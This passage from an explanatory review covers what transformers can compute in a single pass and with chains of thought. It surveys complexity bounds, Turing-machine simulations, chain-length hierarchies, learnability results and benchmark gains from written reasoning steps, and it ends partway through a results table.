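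Some limits depend only on the weaker conjecture that TC0 is smaller than P. If that holds, no transformer can use a single pass to evaluate every circuit described in its prompt, because this problem is complete for P. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can evaluate such circuits if their depth has a fixed limit. The difficulty therefore comes from the circuit's depth, not from following its description.

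If the network has constant precision, the limit on the cup puzzle can be proved without a conjecture. Such a network can compute only what AC0 circuits can, and they cannot compute parity. Tracking two cups amounts to computing parity, so the network cannot track two cups, let alone five. But we learn little about serial computation from this proof, because parity has a shallow solution.

Merrill and Sabharwal restrict their limits in two more ways. The limits concern only exact answers on long enough inputs, so a model may still solve every case that comes up in practice, and they do not apply to a model that reads its own output. They also suggest using transformers to test the conjecture that some NC1 problems lie outside TC0. If a transformer learned such a problem and then solved much harder cases perfectly, this would suggest that the problem belongs to TC0 after all. In some experiments,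 models without a chain of thought do worse on longer inputs, which supports the conjecture but can't prove that no better solution exists.

### A limit without a conjecture

Chen and colleagues avoided the circuit problem by using the fact that positions in a decoder, the type of transformer used in current language models, cannot attend to later text. Most circuits don't have this restriction. If a prompt gives information before the text that shows what it is for, the network has to process that information without the later text.

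Their task is a chain of table lookups. The network starts with a number and looks it up in the first table. It combines the result with a number from the query at the end of the prompt, looks up the combination in the second table, and continues until it has used all *L* tables. The prompt gives the tables in reverse order, so the network reads the last table first. Chen and colleagues proved that a decoder with *L* layers cannot always get the answer right if

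*H* · *d* · *p* ≤ *n*^(2^(−4*L*))

where *H* is the number of attention heads per layer, *d* the length of each head's vectors and *p* the number of bits per number. This theorem doesn't assume anything about TC0.

In their proof, Chen and colleagues model the network as a group of people who each hold one part of the prompt, and each layer as a round of messages. People with later parts can question people with earlier parts and remember the replies, but those who reply remember nothing of the exchange. The replies can carry only a limited number of bits. The proof shows that after each round, many versions of the unread tables would have produced the same replies. At the end, the person who has to answer cannot distinguish between two versions of the last table that lead to different answers.

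*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) used a similar argument to show that a single layer cannot compute *f*(*g*(*x*)) when *f* and *g* are large tables. The layer fails even though the proof supplies the value of *g*(*x*) in the last round, because it cannot then look up *f* at that value.

The theorem of Chen and colleagues covers any fixed number of layers, but it implies little about models of realistic size. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so if *H* · *d* · *p* is 1,000, the theorem applies only to prompts of at least 10^768 tokens. The task also changes with the number of layers, and a decoder with one more layer can do the *L* lookups with a small network. So no single task in the theorem is too hard for decoders of every fixed depth, whereas the five-cups task would be if TC0 and NC1 differ.

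The result doesn't apply to encoders, which are transformers whose positions can also attend to later text. Encoders can do the same lookups with a number of layers proportional to log *L*, and proving a comparable limit for them would require a breakthrough in circuit complexity. A single-layer decoder can also solve the task if it writes down the result of each lookup before starting the next.

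## What a transformer can compute by reading its own tokens

Writing tokens and reading them back lets a transformer compute in more sequential steps, and how much this helps depends on how many tokens it writes. Theorists therefore treat the number of tokens as a resource, like a program's running time, and study which problems a transformer can solve as that number grows.

### Chain length as a resource

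Let T stand for a transformer that reads a string of tokens X and returns its most probable next token. The generation loop then produces longer and longer strings:

f⁰(X) = X

fᵏ⁺¹(X) = fᵏ(X) followed by T(fᵏ(X))

If the transformer returns "c" for the prompt "ab" and "d" for "abc", then f²(ab) is "abcd". To answer a yes-or-no question about a prompt of length *n*, the transformer writes *r*(*n*) tokens, and the last one is its answer. CoT(*r*(*n*)) is the class of questions that some transformer always answers correctly after writing a number of tokens at most proportional to *r*(*n*).

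The same transformer has to work for prompts of every length, so the definition ignores the context window. Kolaitis and Sengupta compare this to the theory of finite automata, machines that have a fixed number of states but can read strings of any length.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved several of the main results. They assume log precision, as they did for single passes, but the number of bits now grows with the logarithm of the prompt and the chain together. When they construct a transformer for a task, they make three more assumptions:

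- Attention is saturated, which means that each head divides its weight equally among the positions with the highest score and ignores the others.
- A position can attend only to earlier positions and not to itself.
- The network can apply layer normalisation to a chosen part of a vector, where a standard transformer rescales the whole vector.

Their limits on what transformers can do hold with or without these three assumptions.

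The table uses two more terms. A regular language is a set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise by reading each string once from left to right. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a fixed set of states and a head that moves along an unlimited tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time.

| Tokens written | What a transformer can solve | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
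| About log *n* | Only problems in TC0, as with no chain | One pass fits inside TC0 |
| About *n* | All regular languages, and more | Log precision, saturated attention, partial normalisation |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P | The same, and no attention to the current position |
| No limit | Everything a Turing machine can compute | Precision that grows with the chain |

A chain of about log *n* tokens adds almost nothing to what a transformer can compute, because a circuit can check all such chains in parallel. With a vocabulary of two tokens, there are only *n* different chains of length log₂ *n*. Li and colleagues describe a circuit that finds the chain the transformer would have written and outputs the answer at its end. This circuit has many more gates than a circuit for a single pass, but its depth is still constant. With a larger vocabulary, the number of chains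 is a higher power of *n*, which TC0 also allows.

### Five cups in *n* tokens

Spelling out each order of the cups took five tokens, but the puzzle needs only one token per move if the vocabulary has a separate token for each of the 120 possible orders. For the three swaps in the earlier example, the transformer then writes the three tokens BACDE, BECDA and AECDB.

The latest order is the token that the network has just read. To find the next swap, one attention head counts the tokens in the chain so far, and another uses that count to attend to the right position in the list. The feedforward network then looks up the order that results from applying the swap to the latest order. Five cups have 120 possible orders and ten possible swaps, so the lookup table has 120 × 10 = 1,200 entries, however long the list is.

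Merrill and Sabharwal use the same construction for every regular language, replacing the orders with the states of the automaton. Their transformer generates *n* + 1 tokens, the last of which is the answer. If TC0 and NC1 differ, neither a single pass nor a chain of about log *n* tokens can solve the cup puzzle for all *n*. These results leave open whether a chain of between log *n* and *n* tokens would be enough.

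Li and colleagues proved a similar result for constant precision by having the transformer evaluate a circuit, one gate per token. For example, a circuit with two inputs might have gate 3 compute NOT of input 1 and gate 4 compute AND of input 2 and gate 3. For the inputs 0 and 1, the transformer writes "1 1", the values of gates 3 and 4. The position vector at each step stores the next gate's type and the positions of its inputs. Attention fetches the input values, and the feedforward network computes the gate. Because each result returns to the bottom layer, *s* tokens are enough for any circuit with *s* gates, however deep it is.

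However, this construction stores the circuit in the position vectors, so it needs a different transformer for each input length. With chains of polynomial length, such transformers solve exactly the problems in P/poly. This class is P without the requirement that a program can generate the circuits, so it includes some problems that no program can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal avoid this dependence on input length by using one transformer for all lengths.

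### A Turing machine written out in tokens

A finite automaton has no memory beyond its current state, which the latest token can store because the number of states is fixed. A Turing machine also has a tape, which can grow too long to copy out at every step. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer instead writes only the change made at each step, and works out a cell's contents from those changes when the machine reads that cell.

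A small machine that adds 1 to a binary number shows how this works. In the state "right", it moves right and leaves the digits alone until it reaches the blank cell after the number. Then it turns round and enters the state "carry", in which it changes each 1 to a 0 and keeps moving left. When it reaches a 0 or a blank, it writes a 1 and halts. Each token records the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. For the input 011, which is 3 in binary, the chain looks like this:

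| Step | Head at cell | Last visit to that cell | Symbol read | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | 0 | right, 0, → |
| 2 | 2 | none | 1 | right, 1, → |
| 3 | 3 | none | 1 | right, 1, → |
| 4 | 4 | none | blank | carry, blank, ← |
| 5 | 3 | step 3 | 1 | carry, 0, ← |
| 6 | 2 | step 2 | 1 | carry, 0, ← |
| 7 | 1 | step 1 | 0 | halt, 1, ← |

The transformer reads and writes only the tokens in the last column. The other columns show what it computes in its layers. At step 6, for example, it works as follows:

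1. One attention head adds up the moves so far. Three moves right and two moves left put the machine's head one cell to the right of its start, at cell 2.
2. Another attention head finds the latest token that the transformer wrote while the machine was at cell 2. This is the token from step 2, so the cell contains a 1. If the machine had never been there, the network would read the symbol from the prompt, or a blank if the prompt didn't reach that far.
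3. The feedforward network looks up the rule for the state "carry" and the symbol 1, which gives the next token.

After the machine halts, the transformer uses the same method to write the result. The latest visits to cells 1, 2 and 3 were at steps 7, 6 and 5, when the machine wrote 1, 0 and 0. The answer is therefore 100, which is binary for 4. Merrill and Sabharwal's machines have several tapes, including a read-only input tape, but the principle is the same.

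The difficult part is comparing head positions. Attention computes averages, so it gives the machine's position *x* only as *x*/*i*, where *i* is the number of tokens it averaged over. The same cell therefore produces different numbers at different points in the chain. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, which scales a vector to length 1. They form the vector (*x*/*i*, 1/*i*, −*x*/*i*, −1/*i*), and scaling it removes *i* altogether. The match between two cells *q* and *k* is then

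(*qk* + 1) / √((*q*² + 1)(*k*² + 1))

which equals 1 if *q* = *k* and is smaller otherwise. A small extra term favours later visits. A position must not attend to itself here, or it would always find itself as the latest visit to the cell.

For cells 2 and 3 the match is 0.990, but for cells 1,000 and 1,001 it is only about 5 × 10⁻¹³ below 1. Saturated attention can still distinguish these cells because it puts all its weight on the highest score. Ordinary softmax attention would give both cells almost the same weight unless the scores were enormous.

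The transformer needs one token for each step of the machine, plus the tokens for the output. The number of layers doesn't depend on how long the machine runs, but the precision grows because the network has to represent larger positions. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives explicit sizes for a similar construction with hard attention, in which the number of layers grows instead. For a machine with one tape and a sequence of up to 2^*r* tokens, where *r* is even, this construction needs 5*r*/2 + 8 layers with three heads each. With *r* = 20, that is 58 layers for about a million tokens.

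*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) gave the first proof that transformers can simulate Turing machines. The proof uses an older design in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output. It assumes hard attention and rational numbers of unlimited precision, and its decoder feeds back vectors, which can carry more information than tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof shows that a decoder alone is enough and can pass everything it needs from one step to the next through ordinary tokens.

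### Tokens compared with computing time

Let TIME(*t*) be the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps proportional to *t*. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, for chains of polynomial length,

TIME(*r*) ⊆ CoT(*r*) ⊆ TIME(*r*² + *n*²)

where the right-hand side leaves out logarithmic factors. The left half follows from the simulation above. For the right half, a Turing machine has to imitate the transformer. The transformer makes *n* + *r* passes, one for each token of the prompt and the chain. In each pass, attention compares the newest position with up to *n* + *r* keys. This makes up to (*n* + *r*)² comparisons, and each takes little time because the numbers have only logarithmically many bits. A prompt of 1,000 tokens and a chain of 9,000 would involve at most 100 million comparisons per attention head.

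Writing one token can therefore involve much more work than one step of a Turing machine, which reads only one cell on each tape. Nobody knows whether this extra work can always save tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that proving chains can always be shorter than the machine's running time by much more than a logarithmic factor would be a major advance in complexity theory.

Squaring the number of steps doesn't take a problem out of P. If a transformer writes *n*³ tokens, a Turing machine can do the same work in roughly *n*⁶ steps, which is still a fixed power of *n*. A transformer can also simulate a Turing machine that takes *n*³ steps by writing about *n*³ tokens. Chains of polynomial length therefore solve exactly the problems in P. These include evaluating any circuit described in the prompt, which no single pass can do if TC0 is smaller than P. Some problems in P need only quite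 short chains. For example, about *n*² tokens are enough to determine whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets.

Merrill and Sabharwal also proved a limit on memory. A computer can simulate a chain of *r* tokens by storing the tokens written so far, computing the next pass with very little extra memory, and then erasing that work. This takes memory proportional to *r* + log *n*, so a chain of *r* tokens can't solve a problem that needs more memory than that, even though each pass involves a lot of calculation.

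### Longer chains solve more problems

These bounds don't rule out that chains of *n* tokens are already as powerful as chains of *n*² tokens. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that they are not. For any reasonable function *r*(*n*) that is at least *n*, and any ε > 0,

CoT(*r*) ⊊ CoT(*r*^(1+ε))

where ⊊ means that the first class lies inside the second and is smaller. Some problem is therefore solvable with about *n*^1.01 tokens but not with any fixed multiple of *n*.

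Complexity theorists have known since 1965 that Turing machines can solve more problems if they have more time. They prove this Time Hierarchy Theorem with a machine that runs any other machine from its description and returns the opposite answer. It isn't clear how a transformer could read a description of another transformer and run it in this way. Le and colleagues therefore took the theorem for Turing machines and carried it over with Merrill and Sabharwal's bounds. They rounded the square and its logarithmic factors up to a cube:

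CoT(*r*) ⊆ TIME(*r*³) ⊊ TIME(*r*⁹) ⊆ CoT(*r*⁹)

This shows that *r*⁹ tokens are more powerful than *r* tokens, but it doesn't cover smaller increases. To address those, Le and colleagues adapted padding, a technique that makes a problem look easier by making its input longer.

Take *r* = *n* and ε = 1, and suppose that CoT(*n*) and CoT(*n*²) were equal. Pick any problem that a transformer solves with *m*³ tokens on inputs of length *m*.

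1. Add *m*^1.5 stars to the end of each input. For long inputs nearly all of the new length, *N*, consists of stars, so *N* is about *m*^1.5 and *m*³ is about *N*².
2. A transformer that ignores the stars can solve the padded problem just as before, with *m*³ tokens, or about *N*². The padded problem is therefore in CoT(*N*²).
3. By the supposition, it is also in CoT(*N*), so some other transformer solves it with about *N* tokens.
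4. Build a last transformer that receives the original input, writes the *m*^1.5 stars itself, and then continues like the transformer in step 3. It needs only about *m*^1.5 tokens in total, which is fewer than *m*².

Every problem solvable with *m*³ tokens would then be solvable with *m*², and so, by the supposition, with *m*. Repeating the argument raises the exponent from 3 to 5 and then to 9. This contradicts the earlier result that more problems can be solved with *r*⁹ tokens than with *r*, so the supposition is false. For ε = 0.01, the same argument takes ten rounds.

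Most of the technical work goes into making one transformer ignore the stars and another write the correct number of them. Le and colleagues do this with position vectors that also contain the length of the original input and the number of stars. Their method doesn't work for chains shorter than the input, so they leave that case unresolved.

The proof doesn't depend on any conjecture, because the Time Hierarchy Theorem is itself proved. It also implies that some problem is solvable with *n*^1.01 tokens but not in a single pass, since a chain of *n* tokens can do anything that a single pass can. This is consistent with the fact that nobody has found a problem in P that lies outside TC0, because TC0 circuits may have *n*^100 gates, whereas a transformer of fixed size does only about *n*² work in one pass. The unconditional result shows only that a longer chain allows more total work. Whether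 the order of the steps also matters still depends on conjectures such as TC0 ≠ NC1. Because the proof works by contradiction, it doesn't identify a particular problem that needs the longer chain.

### How much of the power belongs to the loop

All these results combine the loop with a transformer, so they don't show how much each contributes. Some researchers have kept the loop and replaced the transformer with something much simpler.

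Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, used linear predictors, which give each possible next token a score by multiplying the earlier tokens' vectors by fixed weights and adding up the results. In a single step, such a predictor can't even compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. It can do so if it first writes down an intermediate bit *z*, which is 1 if both inputs are 1. The answer is then 1 if

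*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*z* ≥ 1

and each of the two steps only compares a weighted sum with a threshold. The choice of a token makes the difference, because turning a score into a definite 0 or 1 is not a linear operation. Malach proved that linear predictors trained on suitable chains can approximate any function that a Turing machine computes efficiently.

Malach also trained a network with 775 million weights and no attention to multiply two four-digit numbers step by step. It did about as well as Goat, a transformer with 7 billion weights that other researchers had trained for arithmetic. He concluded that much of the power of language models comes from training them to predict tokens in sequence rather than from the transformer's design.

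Malach's theorem allows a different predictor at every step, whereas a language model uses the same weights each time. This is an important weakness, because separate predictors can store a program with one instruction in each. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, studied the case in which the same predictor is used at every step. They showed that the number of training examples then need not grow with the length of the chain. But when the predictor was a simple linear threshold, their method of evaluating a circuit needed a chain that grew exponentially with the circuit's depth.

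Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026) avoided this exponential growth in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*. Their predictor is a single artificial neuron, which multiplies the most recent tokens by fixed weights, adds the results and applies a simple function such as a threshold. It can evaluate any circuit with *n* inputs and *s* gates, using on the order of *ns* + *s*² weights and *s*² tokens. With a suitable circuit, it can also simulate a Turing machine that runs for a polynomial number of steps.

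The main obstacle is that the neuron's weights stay at fixed distances from the newest token, so a weight meant for one pair of gates would also affect any other pair the same distance apart. Magen and colleagues avoid this with a Sidon set, a set of numbers in which no two pairs have the same difference. For example, the differences in the set 0, 1, 4, 6 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, each occurring once. If four gates write their results at positions with this spacing, each pair of gates has its own distance and therefore its own weight. A chain with *s* gates has about *s*²/2 pairs, and each needs a different distance, which is why the chain needs on the order of *s*² tokens.

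Magen and colleagues also trained a neuron to reproduce, step by step, the internal values of an image-recognition network. The neuron gave the same answer as the network on about 99% of the test images. They showed that threshold neurons can be learned efficiently from complete chains. Learning from the final answers alone is hard in general, given a standard assumption from cryptography.

The loop can therefore supply all the depth, even when each step does very little computation. The single neuron is still far more limited in its uses than a transformer. Its weights contain the whole circuit, so a longer input or a larger computation needs a bigger neuron. Its input bits must also be rearranged beforehand to suit the size of the circuit. The neuron needs about *s*² tokens for a circuit of *s* gates, while Li and colleagues' transformers need one token per gate.

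Attention lets a transformer use the same weights for lists of any length, because it can search for the information each step needs. In the cup puzzle, the next move is always about *n* places back from the newest token. A weight tied to that distance would work for only one list length, but an attention head can use its count to find the right move whatever the list's length.

The loop also can't make up for a network's lack of information about order. Pérez and colleagues showed that without position vectors, their transformer gives the same output for any two strings with the same proportion of each letter. It can't distinguish "a" from "aa", so it can't compute parity, no matter how many steps it takes. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction doesn't need position vectors because the network can compute each position using a start marker and the ban on attending to later tokens.

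### Softmax attention

The earlier proofs that transformers with a chain can simulate every Turing machine assumed some form of hard or saturated attention, but real models use softmax. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, proved the result for softmax attention with scores multiplied by log *n*. They avoided the precise search for the last visit to a cell by simulating a counter machine, which has no tape. It has only a few counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero, but it can compute everything a Turing machine can.

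In their construction, each token records which rule the machine has just applied. The network finds the value of a counter by counting how often each rule occurs in the chain. To check whether a string has an even number of *a*'s, for example, the machine repeatedly subtracts 2. Let τ be the token for one subtraction. After each τ, the network computes

(number of *a*'s) − 2 × (number of τ's)

and writes another τ if the result is positive, or accepts if it is zero. With four *a*'s the results are 2 and 0, so it accepts. With five they are 3, 1 and −1, after which no rule applies and it rejects.

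Counting ignores the order of the letters, so this method can't recognise palindromes. Jiang and colleagues solved this by adding to the attention scores a fixed term that depends on the two positions involved. The transformer first writes dummy tokens until the binary digits of the text's length encode where each letter occurs in the input. The counters can then start from that number. This takes more than two million tokens for 20 letters, so the proof shows that the task is possible without giving an efficient way to do it.

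Jiang and colleagues also proved that an idealised training procedure, which prefers simpler transformers, would find a solution that works for all lengths once its training examples were long enough. They tested this by actually training models on five arithmetic tasks, including recognising prime numbers, with inputs of up to 100 tokens. With binary numbers and the extra position term, the models reached 100% accuracy on all five tasks, even on inputs of 201 to 300 tokens. Without the term, their accuracy at those lengths was zero.

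## Whether trained models of finite size get the theoretical benefit

The theorems about chains of thought don't settle whether real models benefit from them. The theorems let the text grow without limit, and many also let the numerical precision grow, while a real model has a fixed context window and uses 16- or 32-bit numbers. They prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. A chain that solves a problem in principle may also be too long to be practical.

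### Finite windows and finite computers

With a finite window and greedy decoding, a language model is a finite-state machine, so it can recognise only regular languages. If its vocabulary has *V* tokens and its window is *N* tokens long, a full window can hold any of *V*^*N* texts, and each text determines the next token and so the next window. If the model runs for long enough without stopping, it must return to an earlier window, and from then on it repeats itself forever.

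With *V* tokens and a window of *N* positions, the number of states is *V*ᴺ, not *V* × *N*, because every position can hold any token. For example, two tokens and three positions give 2³ = 8 texts. For DeepSeek-V4, with 129,280 tokens and a window of one million, the number of states has about 5.1 million digits.

However, every physical computer is finite too. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 137 billion bits, so its number of states has about 41 billion digits, far more states than it could ever pass through. Formally it is a finite-state machine, but it can still sort a list, and the theory of algorithms still applies to it.

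It is more useful to compare the number of steps a task needs with the number a model can take. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, a transformer simulates one step of a Turing machine per token, so a window of a million tokens allows somewhat fewer than a million steps. That is a serious limit, since an ordinary processor executes a million instructions in about a millisecond. It restricts the size of the tasks a model can do, but many tasks that are impossible in a single pass still fit within it.

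### Driving an existing model as a universal computer

One way around the limit of the context window is to keep the text outside the model. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) did this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*.

They used a Lag system, a simple kind of computer that Hao Wang described in 1963. It works on a string of symbols. At each step it reads the first few symbols, finds the rule for them, adds the rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. If every rule just outputs the first symbol it reads, ABC becomes BCA and then CAB, so every symbol eventually returns to the front. Other rules change some symbols as they move from the front to the end, which lets the system imitate a Turing machine. Each symbol then records the content of one tape cell and, if the machine's head is there, the machine's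 state.

Schuurmans and his coauthors started from a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine given a description of it. The machine has only 15 states and two tape symbols. They converted it into 2,027 rules that each read two symbols, and put all the rules into a prompt. At each step, the model receives this prompt and two symbols from the string, and its answer is added to the end of the string. The reading position then moves forward one symbol.

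Each call contains only the fixed prompt and two symbols, so every possible case could be tested. The model applied all 2,027 rules correctly with the temperature at zero and the random seeds fixed.

The machinery outside the model contributes a lot to this result. It stores a string of unlimited length and chooses which two symbols the model sees at each step. In ordinary generation a model reads the latest tokens, but here it reads near the front of the string while its output goes to the far end. Sixteen of the rules output two symbols instead of one. Schuurmans and colleagues proved that without such rules the string could never grow and the system would not be universal.

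They call the model "unaided" because nothing outside it applies the rules. This is reasonable, since a Turing machine's tape is also separate from the part that applies its rules. But they also proved that a 4-gram model, which is just a table that gives the next symbol after any three, could replace the language model, so being universal in this sense requires only that a model look up rules reliably.

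It is also extremely slow. On a string of *n* symbols, one move of the Turing machine to the left takes 2*n* calls to the model, and one move to the right takes at least

*n*(*n* − 1)² + 3*n*

With 100 symbols, that is 200 calls for a move to the left and 980,400 for a move to the right.

In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) repeated the demonstration with Meta's Llama 4 and a smaller set of 1,857 rules. They then tried untrained networks with random weights. Additional networks learned a codebook that translates the symbols into inputs for the random network and its outputs back into symbols. Random networks above a certain size also applied all the rules.

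They conclude that training makes a model easier to direct, which they call programmability, but adds no computing power. They argue that when a model fails at a task, the failure is in principle one of prompting. But the codebook came from training on the same 1,857 rules, so the result still depended partly on training. The argument about prompting also ignores the amount of computation required, since a prompt that needs a million calls for one step is of no practical use. And if an untrained network is already universal, universality can't explain why trained models do better with a chain than without one.

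### How long a chain has to be

Theorists can prove that some tasks can't be solved with a short chain of thought. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, assuming that each attention head reads exactly one position. Their bounds ignore constant factors and apply to the worst input of each length, so some inputs may need only shorter chains.

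| Task | Least possible length | Best chain they found |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of *N* bits | *N* | *N* |
| Middle bit of the product of two *N*-bit numbers | *N* | *N* log *N*, for the whole product |
| Median of *N* numbers | *N* | *N* |
| Finding whether a route exists in a network with *E* one-way links and *V* points | *E* log *V* | *E* log *V* |

Their proof starts with Hahn's method of fixing some of the input bits so that every vector in the network depends on at most *c* of the remaining bits, where *c* is a constant. They then go through the chain one token at a time, fixing about *c* · *H* · *L* more bits to determine each token, for *H* heads and *L* layers. If the chain is much shorter than the input, most of the bits are still free at the end, but the answer can no longer change, so the transformer can't be computing parity.

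Heads that read one position each do not always need many steps to take in *N* bits, because the whole input can influence which position a head reads. For example, a single head can check whether a string contains only 1s by looking for a 0 anywhere in it, without a chain of thought.

Amiri and colleagues also proved that, with hard attention, a regular language either can be recognized in a single pass or requires a chain that grows in proportion to the input. Tracking the five cups is at least as hard as parity, so a model with hard attention cannot do it with a chain much shorter than the list of moves.

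A softmax transformer, by contrast, can compute parity without any chain. Nobody knows whether some softmax transformer could also learn to solve these tasks with much shorter chains. Experiments by Amiri and colleagues suggest that it is difficult to shorten the chains by much. They trained transformers to compute the parity of up to 500 bits, using chains that gave the running parity after every bit or only after every *k*-th bit. The transformers succeeded for *k* up to about 3. When the task was to find the median, leaving out every second step already caused some failures.

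The content of the chain matters as well as its length. To compute the parity of *N* bits with a chain of identical dots, a hard-attention transformer would need the chain's length to grow faster than any fixed power of *N*.

Whether these lengths are practical depends on the size of the problem. Leaving out constant factors, the parity of 1,000 bits takes about 1,000 tokens, and a network with 1,000 points and 10,000 links takes about 100,000. Multiplying two 1,000-bit numbers by the method taught in school takes about a million steps, which would fill DeepSeek-V4's context window, while the shortest known chain takes about 10,000. Chains this long are possible but wasteful for jobs a small program does instantly, and Amiri and colleagues suggest that models may do better using tools for them.

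### Why written steps make a task easier to learn

Training may fail to find a solution even if a simple one exists. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, shows this with the task of counting how often a letter occurs in a text. A model could store the number of "r"s in each token of its vocabulary and add up these numbers over the text. This always gives the right total, so splitting words into tokens doesn't make the task impossible, yet language models often miscount letters. A trained model's failure therefore doesn't prove that its architecture can't do the task. Boman points out that a proof of what an architecture can compute doesn't establish what a trained model has learned.

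Written steps can make a solution much easier to find. Suppose a network has to learn whether four bits contain an odd number of 1s (their parity), and the training examples give only the final answers. A network that uses three of the bits correctly and ignores the fourth is right half the time, no better than guessing, because the fourth is as likely to be 0 as 1, and a 1 reverses the answer. Training improves the weights in small steps, but here accuracy doesn't show when the network is nearly right.

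Now suppose that the examples also give the parity so far after each bit. For the input 1011, the chain is 1, 1, 0, 1:

| Step | Next input bit | Parity before | Parity written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each step depends on only two bits, so the network has only four cases to learn. It must write 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Every step uses this rule, so one example trains the network on it four times. Supervised training supplies the correct earlier steps, so the network can still learn from step 3 after making a mistake at step 2.

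With only 16 inputs, a network could memorise the answers. The steps help much more when the four bits that determine the answer are hidden in a string of 100. There are 3,921,225 ways to choose four bits out of 100, and a choice with three bits right looks no better than any other wrong choice. If the examples contain the running parity of the hidden bits, a learner can find them one at a time, with only 100 + 99 + 98 + 97 = 394 candidates to consider. Amiri and colleagues cite several proofs that intermediate steps help with hidden parities.

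They add that the difficulty of searching doesn't explain why transformers struggle with the parity of a whole string, where every bit matters and there is nothing to search for. They explain this using earlier work by Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin on sensitivity, the number of input bits that change the answer when flipped one at a time. For the parity of *N* bits, the sensitivity is always *N*. A transformer can represent such a function only with weights so finely balanced that tiny changes ruin it, and training on long strings rarely finds them. With a chain, each step depends on only a few bits, so the weights don't have to be as exact.

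All this assumes that somebody supplies the correct steps. A model that learns from a reward for the final answer has to find useful steps by itself.

### Learning chains that extend to longer inputs

A model that learns to write chains of 20 steps may still fail at 200. Huang and colleagues studied this for gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, whereas Jiang and colleagues' result on learning had assumed an idealised procedure.

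Huang and colleagues studied a network with one layer, softmax attention and no position vectors, trained on examples with complete chains. Each problem gives a starting value and a list of actions that link one variable to the next, such as *b* = +*a* and *c* = −*b*. They proved that gradient descent teaches the network to work out the values one after another. One version of the task is equivalent to following a single cup while somebody rearranges five. Like the full puzzle, this is too hard for a single pass if TC0 and NC1 differ. Huang and colleagues believe theirs is the first proof that gradient descent can learn such a task with a chain.

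After training on short lists of actions, the network can solve longer ones, but how much longer depends on the task. On a dial, only one action takes the pointer from any given mark to any other, and the network can solve far longer lists than those it trained on. With cups, many different rearrangements take a cup from place 2 to place 4, and the network can solve only lists that are longer by a constant factor.

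Huang and colleagues trace this difference to attention. To write the next value, the network has to attend to the latest value and the next action in the list. With the dial, almost all of its attention goes to these two. With the cups, some goes to other parts of the text, which weakens the signal as the list grows.

The network can get past this limit by training on its own output. It solves lists twice as long as those it learned from, trains on the chains it wrote, then doubles the length again. Ten rounds of doubling make the lists about a thousand times longer. Huang and colleagues proved that this works up to the maximum length their setting allows. Their experiments with a six-mark dial and rearrangements of five objects agreed with the theory.

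This shows that training can find the weights the theorems describe. It doesn't establish how often that happens in a many-layer network trained on ordinary text.

### Where a chain doesn't help

A chain of thought is useful only if there is something to work out. Yu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities*, studied transformers that must memorize a list of *N* questions and their answers. The answers may follow no rule, as in a telephone directory. They proved that with fixed precision, some lists require a number of weights roughly proportional to *N*, whether or not the transformer writes a chain.

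Storing a list of *N* arbitrary answers takes a number of weights at least proportional to *N*, because the information in the list grows in proportion to *N* and each weight can store only a fixed number of digits. A chain of thought can't supply information the weights don't hold, because the model produces the chain from the question and those same weights.

In one artificial situation, a chain can even hinder the model. If chains and questions use the same symbols, a question followed by the start of its chain may be identical to a longer question with a different answer, and the model can't tell them apart. Yu and colleagues showed that adding a symbol that never occurs in a question solves this problem.

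They also studied arithmetic with remainders, in which a transformer evaluates expressions such as 3 + (2 − 1) × 5 by rewriting them in simpler and simpler forms. For any limit on length, some transformer correctly evaluates every expression within that limit. But no single transformer can do this for all lengths if the score of its chosen token must always exceed the next best by a fixed margin. This is consistent with the proof that chains of thought can solve every problem in P, because the construction in that proof allows precision to grow and separates distant tape cells by smaller and smaller differences.

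Yu and colleagues infer that chains of thought probably have no effect on difficult problems that have no explicit algorithm. Their theorems don't establish this. A problem may have plenty of structure that written steps can use even if nobody has found a complete method for solving it.

### Measurements on language models

Most of these experiments used small networks trained on a single puzzle. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested general language models on standard questions. The models, all from 2024, were two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 7 and 32 billion weights, and a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. On most tests, a model had to answer within 32 tokens when it wasn't allowed a chain, and could write up to 2,048 when it was. The larger Qwen model had these scores:

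| Test | Without a chain | With a chain |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 39.9% | 93.8% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 31.9% | 87.3% |
| HumanEval (short computer programs) | 62.2% | 85.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) | 82.0% | 84.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 94.5% | 95.2% |

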